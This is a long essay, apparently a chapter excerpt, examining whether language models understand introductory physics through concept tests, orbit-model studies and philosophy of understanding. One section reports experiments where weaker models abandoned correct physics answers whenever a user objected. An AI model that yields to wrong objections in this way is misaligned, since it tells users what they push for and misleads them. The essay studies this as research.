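They also checked whether the models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate session whether what it had written was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so in only about 2%. A model that consistently misunderstood a concept would pass this test, so GPT-4o's errors can't all come from a fixed wrong idea like the five-eight-five haiku.

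In the last experiment, each model answered a question from a standard test, wrote related questions, answered those and graded its own answers. One Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked that answer wrong. The models' grades were wrong 31% of the time, a rate the paper doubles. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, but it is one only if every slip in grading counts as misunderstanding. The models also had to write slightly wrong answers and mark them as wrong, and a model can fail at that because its intended mistake wasn't a mistake.

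### Students recite definitions too

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, that doubling the classification error rates makes the numbers look worse, and that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The post overcorrects by halving the error rates in all three columns, although only the classification figures had been doubled. Its author still guesses that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did.

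The objection about definitions is especially strong in physics. The FCI exists because students could recite Newton's laws and still answer that a truck exerts more force on a car in a collision than the car exerts on the truck, so a physics teacher wouldn't accept a definition as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection. They also tried requiring some correct classifications in addition to the definition, and this only modestly improved the models' performance on further examples.

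Some of the tasks may also measure something other than the concept. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and reasonable people could disagree about such labels. A model may fail to rhyme because it has a poor grasp of how words sound. These problems don't undermine the general argument that a test validated on people is safe to use on a model only if people share all the model's ways of misunderstanding. But the error rates are weak evidence of how often a current model that can state Newton's third law would misapply it.

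### A model trained only on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that produces them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on the positions of planets and no text.

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two masses:

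$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the Sun's pull on each kilogram of Jupiter is about 1/27 of its pull on each kilogram of the Earth. The same law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

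Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained the model to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A planet hardly moves between two observations, which makes such a high figure easier to reach, but the model's squared error one step ahead was still about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

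Their probe then tests what the model treats as similar. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next, and together they are called the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with a different made-up quantity calculated from the state. They trained a separate copy of the model briefly on each and had it predict the quantity for new orbits. For two orbits *i* and *j*, they measured how alike the predictions *m* were across all the copies:

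$$I_{ij} = -\,\text{average of } (m_i - m_j)^2$$

A model that had organised its knowledge around the state would give similar predictions for two planets in similar states, whichever quantity it had just learned. This model often gave different predictions for orbits in similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

They also trained the model to predict the force itself, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. For five samples of solar systems it returned five formulas, none of them Newton's. Two of them were

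$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)), \qquad F \propto \sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

Three of the five formulas didn't include distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the true state of each system, the same search found the inverse-square law every time.

These formulas don't show that the model used those laws, because a formula search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions alone don't reveal the force on it. Vafa and colleagues eased this problem by giving the model two known forces from each test orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses circling their common balance point. In that case the positions do reveal both masses, because each body's distance to the balance point gives the ratio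 of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their total. The search still returned a wrong law, in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

A model can do well at its training task with much less than the full state. Vafa and colleagues found the same in the board game Othello, where models almost always predicted legal moves. When they trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

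### General language models on the same problem

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports on this work and quotes Vafa as saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". The main experiment didn't involve language models, despite the article's headline. A model trained only on orbits would have had to discover the law of gravity, while a general language model was trained on text that states Newton's law thousands of times and only has to recognize that it applies.

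Vafa and colleagues did run a small test of this with three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with an "outcome" given for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. The outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the prompt didn't mention force. In the printed example, the planet starts 27.0 astronomical units from the sun and ends 25.6 away, so by the inverse-square law the outcome should rise by

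$$\left(\frac{27.0}{25.6}\right)^2 - 1 \approx 11\%$$

Most of the predictions were poor, and in no case did the formula search recover Newton's law.

This is a failure to recognise where a known law applies, much like the failures with disguised problems. The evidence is weak, because the test covered only five solar systems and a physicist might also need several guesses to work out what an unlabelled column of tiny numbers stands for. Repeating the test with the word "force" in the prompt would have helped show how much of the failure came from not recognising the quantity.

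### Kepler's method and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit model's failure to the way it was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the model had to learn from scratch that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and its internal representation of a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds, which is too imprecise for calculating the inverse square of a distance.

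Liu and colleagues gave their own model plain coordinates instead. They also added a little noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. Its predictions improved, but it still relied more on ellipses than on forces. The last change was to limit how far back the model could look. In Newtonian mechanics, the two latest positions are enough, if the time step Δ*t* is short:

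$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{previous}} - \frac{GM}{r^3}\,\vec r_{\text{now}}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun, whose mass is *M*. A model given only two positions can't reliably fit an ellipse, which strongly favors calculating the sun's pull instead.

To find out what their models had calculated, Liu and colleagues looked for physical quantities in the numbers inside them. The scores below run from 0, when a quantity can't be read off any better than by guessing its average, to 1, when it can be read off perfectly:

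| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

So the same kind of network learned an approach closer to Newton's or to Kepler's depending on how much of the past it was given. The Keplerian model also predicted better, because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise. Choosing between the two models by their forecasts would therefore have favored the one with the less accurate version of the force.

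This answers the suggestion that such networks can't represent Newtonian force at all. It doesn't show that the networks find it without guidance, since Liu and colleagues knew which answer they wanted and restricted the model accordingly. Their setup was also easier, with a stationary sun of fixed mass. They speculate that the Newtonian version would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

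### What it means to find force inside a model

The method behind that table is called a linear probe. A researcher records the numbers *h* inside a model for many inputs, then looks for fixed weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

$$\text{force} \approx w \cdot h + b$$

If the weights also work on inputs that the researcher didn't use to find them, the model's internal numbers contain the force in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a date determines the day of the week, but a person can write down the date without thinking about the weekday. Vafa and colleagues point out that if several quantities are readable, a probe can't show which one the model relies on. In the table, even the "wrong" quantity scores about 0.9 each time. A better test is to change the internal numbers and see whether the predictions change as they would if the force were different,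 much as Li, Andersen and Lewis did with metaphors.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, approached the question from the training side. They trained orbit models to report physical quantities in addition to predicting positions. One of these was angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit:

$$L = \mu\,(x v_y - y v_x)$$

where *x* and *y* give the planet's position relative to its star, *v* its velocity and *μ* a mass that depends on both bodies. The extra training improved the forecasts, even though the models made them without using the reported value. But better reports of a physical quantity didn't always come with better long-range forecasts, so the two can come apart.

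Models trained on images can capture a physical quantity only partially. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tries to estimate the force of a robot's grip from the internal activations of image and video models. Estimates from DINOv3, an image model, rose and fell somewhat with the real force (a correlation of 0.41), but they were almost useless for determining how large the force was.

All these models learned from coordinates, images or video. A language model learned most of what it can do with the concept of force from people's descriptions and calculations, and it may represent force quite differently. The other models' failures and successes are therefore not direct evidence about language models.

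### Changing the laws of physics

Researchers can test general language models more directly by changing a law of physics and having the model work out the new one. NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, does this with 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). Each task modifies a known law, and the model has to recover the formula by choosing its own experiments.

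Suppose, for example, that gravity weakened with the cube of the distance. If two bodies one metre apart attracted each other with a force of 8 units, the force at two metres would be 1 unit, while Newton's law predicts 2. A single measurement at two metres would show that a model reciting Newton's law was wrong. In harder NewtonBench tasks, the altered law is part of a larger system of equations, as *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) explains, so the model can't observe the law's effect in isolation.

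The main score depends on whether the formula has the right form, regardless of the values of its constants. Good predictions alone wouldn't be enough, because a wrong law can fit well over a limited range. For example, a force proportional to 1/r^2.1 drifts from an inverse-square force by only 7% when the distance doubles.

NewtonBench still gives the model the relevant variables from the start, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises recent tests of this type because they mostly alter the parameters of standard laws, which leaves out the conceptual part of discovery. In its own test, a model places particles in a simulated world with an unusual force law, watches how they move, and revises its guess about the law.

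*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes 14 scenes that each change one physical law and, as a control, an ordinary room with three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. The control is useful because a model that expects a trick might find one in every scene. A physicist who understands how balls fall should also be able to tell when no law has been changed.

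Success on such tests would be much better evidence than a high FCI score that a model can use the idea of a force law beyond familiar cases. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may choose poor experiments or fit a curve badly, and neither has much to do with understanding force. In Zhang's invented worlds, the mistake itself was visible, for instance when Gemini 3.1 Pro kept reverting to Newton's second law.

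### Keeping a right answer under pushback

A simpler test of consistency is to disagree with the model. If it understands the question, it should keep a right answer and give up a wrong one. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn tried this with their altered version of the FCI question about the ball on a string and with the basketball on the ramp. They inserted an invented answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user object in favour of a different answer. They ran every combination of answer and objection ten times.

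On the ball question, the weakest models followed every objection, right or wrong. GPT-5's behaviour depended on how much it reasoned:

| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 8% | 15% |
| Low | 38% | 70% |
| Medium | 23% | 90% |
| High | 8% | 100% |

(The 8% for minimal reasoning follows from the other figures that Dunlap and colleagues published.) GPT-5 was equally hard to talk out of a right answer with minimal and with high reasoning. But with minimal reasoning it was also hard to talk out of a wrong one, so its resistance there had nothing to do with physics. A test that measures only whether a model resists false objections would miss this difference.

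The results from the ramp are more encouraging. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 hardly ever treated the basketball as hollow in its first answers, but it chose that answer nearly every time once the conversation had mentioned a hollow ball. This suggests it could apply the idea but rarely used it unprompted. GPT-4.1 switched between a hollow and a solid ball whenever the user objected, but it never switched from a solid rolling ball to one that slides without friction. It seems to have understood rolling well, but not why it matters whether the ball is hollow.

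Some of the yielding on the ball question was reasonable. Many of the models had trouble with the drawing, not the physics, so it made sense for them to listen to someone who could read it. Each figure in the table is also based on only 40 conversations.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) examines 23 models that face a group whose members all give the same wrong answer. It finds that methods that help a model resist a wrong group also tend to make it less open to a right one, so making a model more resistant to pressure isn't enough by itself. Reasoning seems to avoid this trade-off only when the model can derive the answer for itself. It gave no measurable advantage on two sets of questions, one of difficult science and one of obscure facts, where the models mostly couldn't derive the answers. Reasoning should be more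 useful on concept inventories, since their answers follow from a few laws in a few steps.

### Advanced physics and elementary concepts

Newer models than the ones Mancoridis and colleagues tested do very well on much more advanced material. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored almost full marks on quantum field theory problems, which nobody can solve by reciting definitions. That makes it very hard to defend one reading of the potemkin results, that language models in general can only define concepts and not use them. The score is weaker evidence about how models handle elementary physics, because someone had already put the quantum field theory problems into precise terms. In West's story about the toy trucks, the equation was trivial and the difficulty was noticing who had pushed which toy. GPT-5.2's trouble with the drone also came before any calculation. In both cases, the model reasoned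 about a situation that differed from the one described.

Physics research depends heavily on this step from the world to the equation, and the evidence from research problems is more mixed. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests models on 118 problems from ongoing work in six sciences. In its tasks with real data, a model has to find a formula that makes physical sense and explains new observations better than the published ones do. Current models sometimes succeeded, but not reliably. One obstacle was that they often failed to pick the best of the laws they had proposed, much like the models that wrote an example and then misjudged it.

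When people understand advanced physics, we usually infer that they understand elementary physics too, so we don't give a physics professor the FCI to check whether she understands Newton's third law. The inference is reasonable because people generally learn the elementary parts first and keep using them, although a few of the graduate students Hestenes interviewed didn't understand the third law. The inference is weaker for a model, which didn't learn physics in that order. A model that can solve problems in quantum field theory may still answer a question about a toy truck incorrectly. It is probably much less likely to do so than GPT-4 was, but we have to test it on such questions to find out.

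## Whether partial competence amounts to understanding

A model that solves problems in quantum field theory but gets a question about a toy truck wrong has some of the abilities that make up an understanding of physics. It lacks others, or has them only some of the time. Most students are in the same position. Whether we should say that either understands physics depends partly on test results and partly on what understanding is, which philosophers disagree about.

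### From some abilities to all of them

West claimed only that GPT-4 can respond like an expert within the part of conceptual understanding that the FCI captures. It is tempting to go further and conclude that such a model understands introductory physics. Written out, that argument looks like this:

1. Understanding introductory physics consists of several abilities: answering conceptual questions, recognising principles, moving between representations, reasoning with metaphor and analogy, and applying a concept consistently.
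2. Anyone or anything with a high FCI score can answer conceptual questions in general.
3. The model has a high FCI score.
4. So the model can answer conceptual questions in general.
5. Whoever can answer conceptual questions in general has the other abilities too.
6. So the model understands introductory physics.

Premise 2 depends on the FCI's validity, and the evidence for that comes from students. Premise 5 is the weakest step, and people seldom state it. It is roughly true of students, who usually learn to answer questions, draw diagrams and pick principles in the same course. But that reflects how people learn, and the definitions of these abilities don't guarantee it.

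There is direct evidence that models' success on one form of a problem does not reliably carry over to other forms. In the SeePhys Pro test, high-school students who could solve a problem in words could solve it in all four forms about nine times out of ten, while GPT-5.4 managed this slightly less than half the time. Chance explains part of the difference, but a teacher who assumed that success in words meant success in all four forms would be wrong much more often about the model than about the students.

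Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this kind of mistake with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds first examined later.

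GPT-4's 28 correct answers could mean that it understands Newtonian mechanics, or only that it can apply Newtonian mechanics once someone has put the situation into textbook terms. More FCI-style questions can't settle which description is right, but West's question about the toy truck can, because the two descriptions predict different answers to it.

Reynolds gives a commercial example of what can go wrong. Companies advertised that the design of their AI legal research tools prevented invented information. Researchers later tested such tools and found invented information in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

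The argument that a model doesn't understand physics because it misreads diagrams also has a gap, since it depends on the assumption that understanding physics requires the ability to read diagrams.

### Every part, enough parts, or a matter of degree

Suppose that researchers have tested a model and a first-year student on all five abilities, and that the tests are equally fair to both. These scores are invented:

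| Ability | Model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Answering conceptual questions | 97 | 70 |
| Recognising principles | 85 | 65 |
| Moving between representations | 55 | 65 |
| Reasoning with metaphor and analogy | 75 | 60 |
| Applying a concept consistently | 50 | 65 |
| Average | 72 | 65 |

If every ability is necessary and the pass mark is 60, the student understands physics and the model doesn't. This view fits the idea that the abilities involved in understanding should go together. We would doubt the understanding of someone who could state that the truck and the car push equally hard on each other but couldn't draw the two forces. But a blind physicist may never have seen a graph and still understand mechanics better than most people who have. The view is also very strict, since with a pass mark of 70, neither the model nor the student understands physics, and few students in an ordinary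 class would.

Perhaps having enough of the abilities, say any three, is sufficient for understanding. Then the model and the student both understand physics if the pass mark is 60, but only the model does if it is 70. This view allows the blind physicist to count as understanding physics. But nobody has a good reason to require three abilities instead of four. The view also lets a high score on one ability make up for a serious gap in another, so the model would still pass if it scored zero on applying concepts consistently.

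Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, start from the view that understanding comes in degrees. If that is right, and understanding also differs by topic, then the table already gives most of the answer. It would only have to be split into narrower topics, since a model, like a student, may be excellent on falling objects and poor on rolling ones. A university still has to decide who gets a degree, but it can choose a pass mark for that purpose without claiming that understanding begins at that mark.

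This last view seems the most sensible for teachers and for people who use models. Someone who wants textbook solutions checked would do well to ask the model in the table, while someone who has to turn a messy experiment into equations might prefer the student. Under all three views, a student with the model's scores would get the same verdict as the model. But all three views rest on the assumption that understanding consists of testable abilities. Someone who rejects that assumption could say that the model has zero understanding in every row.

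### Understanding as an ability

In *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, Stuart distinguishes understanding why something happens from understanding a whole domain, which requires grasping how its parts are connected. The distinction helps here because someone can understand why a ball flies off in a straight line and still have a poor grasp of mechanics as a whole.

The philosopher Alison Hills described the first of these in detail in *Understanding Why* (2016). On her account, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also reason from cause to result and from result to cause, including in similar cases. Someone who understands why the ball flies straight when its string breaks can work out that a car on an icy bend will also go straight, because the road no longer pushes it sideways. If she is told only that a car went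 straight off the bend, she might suggest ice as the reason.

In 2023, GPT-4 had some but not all of these abilities. It correctly answered the FCI question about two balls that roll off a table, but in the similar case of the toy truck it couldn't reason back from the result to the cause. By Hills's standard its understanding was incomplete, which wasn't apparent from its correct answer to the FCI question.

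One can object that someone might imitate all these abilities by memorizing the explanation for each case. A defender of Hills can answer that the similar cases are endless, so memory will eventually run out. The answer is reasonable, but it means that a short test can't settle whether someone understands or has only memorized. On this view, a model that passes a conceptual test and explains its answers well understands the cases on the test to a considerable degree, and only altered cases will show how far its understanding goes.

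The philosopher of science Henk de Regt is more interested in theories than in single facts. He first developed his account with Dennis Dieks in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), where they argued that whether a theory is intelligible depends on the context and can change over time. In his 2017 book, de Regt counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can see its typical qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a collection of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

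This is very close to what the FCI tests, since most of its questions are about which way something moves or which of two forces is greater. GPT-4 needed no arithmetic to conclude from inertia that the ball would go straight north. De Regt's condition is about working out numbers from the theory, which GPT-4 didn't do, even though everything a language model does is calculation in one sense.

De Regt also requires an explanation that is based on the intelligible theory, fits the facts and is consistent. *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a largely favourable review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that a story made up to fit the facts might also meet these conditions. It adds that de Regt doesn't make clear when an explanation is "based on" a theory.

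The objection about "based on" is the more serious one for language models. GPT-3.5 stated the right principle about the ball on the string and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it. Its explanation mentioned Newton's theory but wasn't based on it. If the conclusion had happened to be right, a reader might not have noticed the gap. On de Regt's account, therefore, a model that identifies the consequences of Newton's laws and explains them correctly has understanding fairly clearly, provided that its answers really come from the laws. A model that fails doesn't clearly lack understanding, because de Regt offers his test of intelligibility as sufficient, not necessary.

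### Giving and asking for reasons

West suggested that GPT-4's success might support inferentialism, and quoted a line that places concepts in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". The philosopher Robert Brandom, the best-known inferentialist, gives the example of a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may identify red things as reliably as a person does, but it doesn't have the concept of red, because it can't infer that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

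For Brandom, making a claim also means taking on a commitment. A student who claims that the truck and the car push equally hard on each other can't then say that the truck pushes harder. If somebody asks why the car is a wreck and the truck is barely scratched, she owes them an answer. Ticking a box hardly counts as making a claim in this sense, so the explanations that West collected should matter more to an inferentialist than GPT-4's score.

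Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn also ran conversations in which a user objected to an answer, and these should matter even more. With high reasoning, GPT-5 usually kept a correct answer and always accepted a correct objection, which is roughly how a good player of Brandom's game behaves. The weakest models accepted every objection, so giving an answer did not commit them to it.

A critic can reply that even GPT-5 isn't committed to anything, since it starts afresh in each conversation and bears no responsibility for what it said in the last one. But this is better evidence that a model lacks lasting memory than that it lacks concepts, since a person with severe amnesia can still reason well within a conversation.

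A more serious difficulty is that Brandom's game includes moves between words and the world. Seeing a drone cross a boat's path entitles someone to make a claim about it, and accepting that a truck is coming is a reason to step aside. GPT-5.2 failed at such a move when it misread the drawing of the drone. If a model explains and defends its answers, an inferentialist could credit it with a good part of the concept of force. How much depends on how well the model connects what it writes with what it is shown.

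### A room, a table and an octopus

Three well-known thought experiments challenge the idea that behaviour is enough for understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a computer program can never by itself produce understanding, and that human understanding comes from causal features of the brain. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols. He becomes so good at following the rules that his written answers look like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese either, because it does nothing that he doesn't do in the room.

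The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six replies to Searle's argument. The best known is the systems reply, which holds that the man, the rules and the symbols together may understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't, just as a brain understands things that no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

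That answer relies on our intuition about a man who does something no man could do. Suppose that a model contains a trillion numbers and uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition for every word it produces. A person who did one of these steps per second would need

$$\frac{2\times 10^{12}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 63{,}000\ \text{years}$$

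for a single word. It is hard to have a trustworthy intuition about what such a system would or wouldn't understand. This doesn't refute Searle, but it makes his example less compelling than it seems at first.

On Searle's view, a model that passes the FCI gets no understanding from its program alone, and the same would be true if it had also mastered diagrams, analogies and toy trucks. If he is right, neither partial nor complete competence is evidence of understanding, and further tests can only show what the model is able to do.

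In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues for a more limited conclusion. He defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and finds each reply by looking it up. The machine could behave just like an intelligent person for that long, even though all the thinking was done beforehand by the people who compiled the conversations.

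A table for the FCI would need only 30 rows. A table for free conversation is another matter. If there are 100 sensible choices for each word, the number of possible exchanges of 40 words is

$$100^{40} = 10^{80}$$

which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't trouble Block, who needs the machine to be conceivable, not buildable. But it matters when we judge real models. A stored answer key is a serious possibility for a short test that has been in print since 1992, and an impossible explanation of success on an unlimited supply of new questions. Real models can also fall somewhere in between, with some stored answers and many narrow rules.

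*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough questioner could detect this without examining the processing. On Block's view, however, we can't tell from a high score whether a model understands unless we also know something about how it arrived at its answers. The same is true of a student in principle, but we already know that no student could memorize the machine's lookup table.

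In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually starts to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. The octopus has never encountered a rope or a coconut, so it can only reply with the kind of praise that has followed such messages before. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) describes them as completely dismissive of the idea that language models understand anything.

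Searle and Block allow the imitation to succeed, whereas Bender and Koller expect it to fail. This makes Bender and Koller's argument easier to test, and it has not held up well for physics problems stated in words. Recent models answer nearly all ordinary problems of this kind correctly, and they could say a lot about a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller's defenders can point out that these models were trained on thousands of descriptions of catapults, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Many models now learn from images too, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them directly.

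The remaining claim is that words have no meaning for a system that has encountered only words, however sensibly it uses them. On that view, a model trained only on text doesn't understand physics, whatever it scores on the FCI or any other test. That may be true, but the octopus example gives the claim little support, because the octopus's failure to answer is what made the example convincing.

### Understanding of another kind

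In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite this result in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and suggest that both sides may have too narrow an idea of what understanding can be.

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they mean compact mental models of what causes what. People seem to have a strong drive to find such models. Astronomers once predicted the planets' positions with an elaborate system of circles upon circles, until Kepler replaced it with ellipses and Newton explained the orbits with a single force. Language models instead learn an enormous number of statistical correlations. If these enable a model to do what an understanding person does, Mitchell and Krakauer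 suggest, we might regard that as a new kind of understanding. It would be better suited to problems that require a great deal of recorded knowledge, while human understanding would be better where data are scarce and causes are clear.

A sceptic may object that if a model predicts well but has no grasp of causes, "a new kind of understanding" could be just a polite way to say that it doesn't understand. Distinguishing two kinds of understanding is useful only if they lead to different behaviour, for instance in how much data a learner needs or how it copes with an unfamiliar situation. Mitchell and Krakauer wrote before ChatGPT's successors existed, and their judgment that models lacked the ability to make analogies is out of date. Their general verdict still makes sense. A model that passes a physics test has shown that it can do what the test requires, but it may have done so without the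 kind of understanding that the test is supposed to detect in people.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for kinds of understanding inside the models. They start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how it is connected. A model has conceptual understanding if it links different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it links concepts into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces many separate facts with one rule that produces them all.

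Their main example of a principle is a small model that learned to add numbers as one adds hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2, except that this clock had 113 hours. At first the model only memorised the sums in its training data. After about 10,000 passes through that data, it also began to get new sums right, because it had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle, a method nobody had given it.

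Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" in which memorised answers, crude shortcuts and general principles all influence the result at once. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that handles the logic of a syllogism correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the premises sound plausible can outweigh it. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that behaviour that would justify crediting a person with understanding may not justify doing so for a language model.

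One could object that people are a mixture too, since even physicists seem to have to suppress naive ideas. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts, but think people can also override them and look for simpler, more unified explanations. This is probably a real difference between people and models, though easy to exaggerate. A student cramming for an exam isn't looking for a unified explanation, and a reasoning model that checks its own work overrides some of its first attempts.

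Their account gives partial competence a more literal meaning than the others do. A model may use a principle for one FCI question and a shortcut for the next, or mix the two within a single answer, and we can't tell which from the total score. It is less clear how much we can learn about the way a large model handles Newton's laws from the way a small one does clock arithmetic.

### One test for people and machines

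De Regt has since helped turn his account into a plan for testing. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, define scientific understanding by what someone or something can do, regardless of the internal mechanisms. They point out that we rarely inspect the mechanisms behind a person's understanding either, and set an exam instead. They also see no reason why only a mechanism like the human brain could produce understanding.

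Their tests would combine questions about what is the case, why it is, and what would happen if things were different. Take a weight that bobs up and down on a spring. A what-question might ask how long one full bounce takes. A why-question might ask why the weight doesn't simply stop in the middle, where the forces on it balance. (It is moving when it gets there, so it carries on.) A what-if question might ask what happens if the spring is four times as stiff. The time for one bounce is

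$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

where *m* is the mass and *k* the stiffness, so the weight would take half as long. Barman and colleagues also suggest asking what happens if the spring breaks. That question is harder in one respect, because the formula no longer applies and the test-taker has to notice this.

They want scientists in each field to write such questions, keep the answers off the internet, and combine the results into a Scientific Understanding Benchmark. A test-taker's score would depend on the number of correct answers, with different weights for different questions. But the choice of weights can decide who comes out ahead. Suppose that a model gets 95% of the what-questions right, 90% of the why-questions and 60% of the what-if questions, while a student gets 60%, 65% and 75%. If the what-if questions carry a share *w* of the total weight and the other two kinds split the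 rest equally, their scores are

$$\text{model} = 92.5(1-w)+60w, \qquad \text{student} = 62.5(1-w)+75w$$

The student gets the higher overall score only if what-if questions carry more than two thirds of the weight. Barman and colleagues regard what-if questions as a sign of more advanced understanding, but they don't say how much more these should count. They acknowledge that agreeing on a threshold for sufficient understanding will be difficult. Publishing the three results separately would avoid most of the problem.

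Even this careful proposal overgeneralizes slightly. Barman and colleagues cite West's first paper to support the claim that some models already outperform a student who has completed a semester of physics, but West compared the models with his students on only one mechanics test.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, propose teaching as another test of understanding. A teacher, human or artificial, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions them separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart, they credit the teacher with scientific understanding. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands the theory might fail because the student is a poor learner, and that a teacher and a student who are equally wrong might pass. They would rather test the student before and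 after the lesson, with different questions each time, and test the teacher separately. The separate test is essential because a good textbook also raises students' scores without understanding anything.

The project was still under way in November 2025, when de Regt discussed it on the podcast *Brain Inspired* (Middlebrooks, 2025, *Does AI understand what it produces?*). His account allows a common scale for people and machines because his kind of understanding doesn't depend on subjective awareness, as *Brain Inspired* notes. Searle would reject the scale for the same reason. The benchmark could show that a model explains springs better than most students, but that result couldn't persuade someone who thinks explaining is only a sign of understanding.

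### Would students pass?

In a 2024 talk, *Large Language Models and Conceptions of Reasoning in Introductory Physics*, West asked whether we would believe that students understand physics if we treated them as we treat AI systems. An examiner who did this would ask a student the same question 30 times, reword it, and set it in a story about a toddler. The examiner would conclude from one wrong answer that the student had only been imitating a physicist, and would suspect a student who got every version right of having heard the answers in a lecture.

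One clear failure is not enough to show that a model lacks understanding. By that standard, hardly anyone would understand introductory physics, and no teacher believes that. Most of the physics graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed had gaps in their grasp of the FCI's concepts, and most of the first-year students in Trento missed the question about the pendulum in free fall.

Fairness requires applying the same idea of understanding to models and students, but the same test may not be equally good evidence for both. A model therefore need not get credit for understanding as readily as a student does. An optician who learns that a patient has memorised the eye chart will switch to a different one. This is fair to the patient, who still has to see only as well as everyone else.

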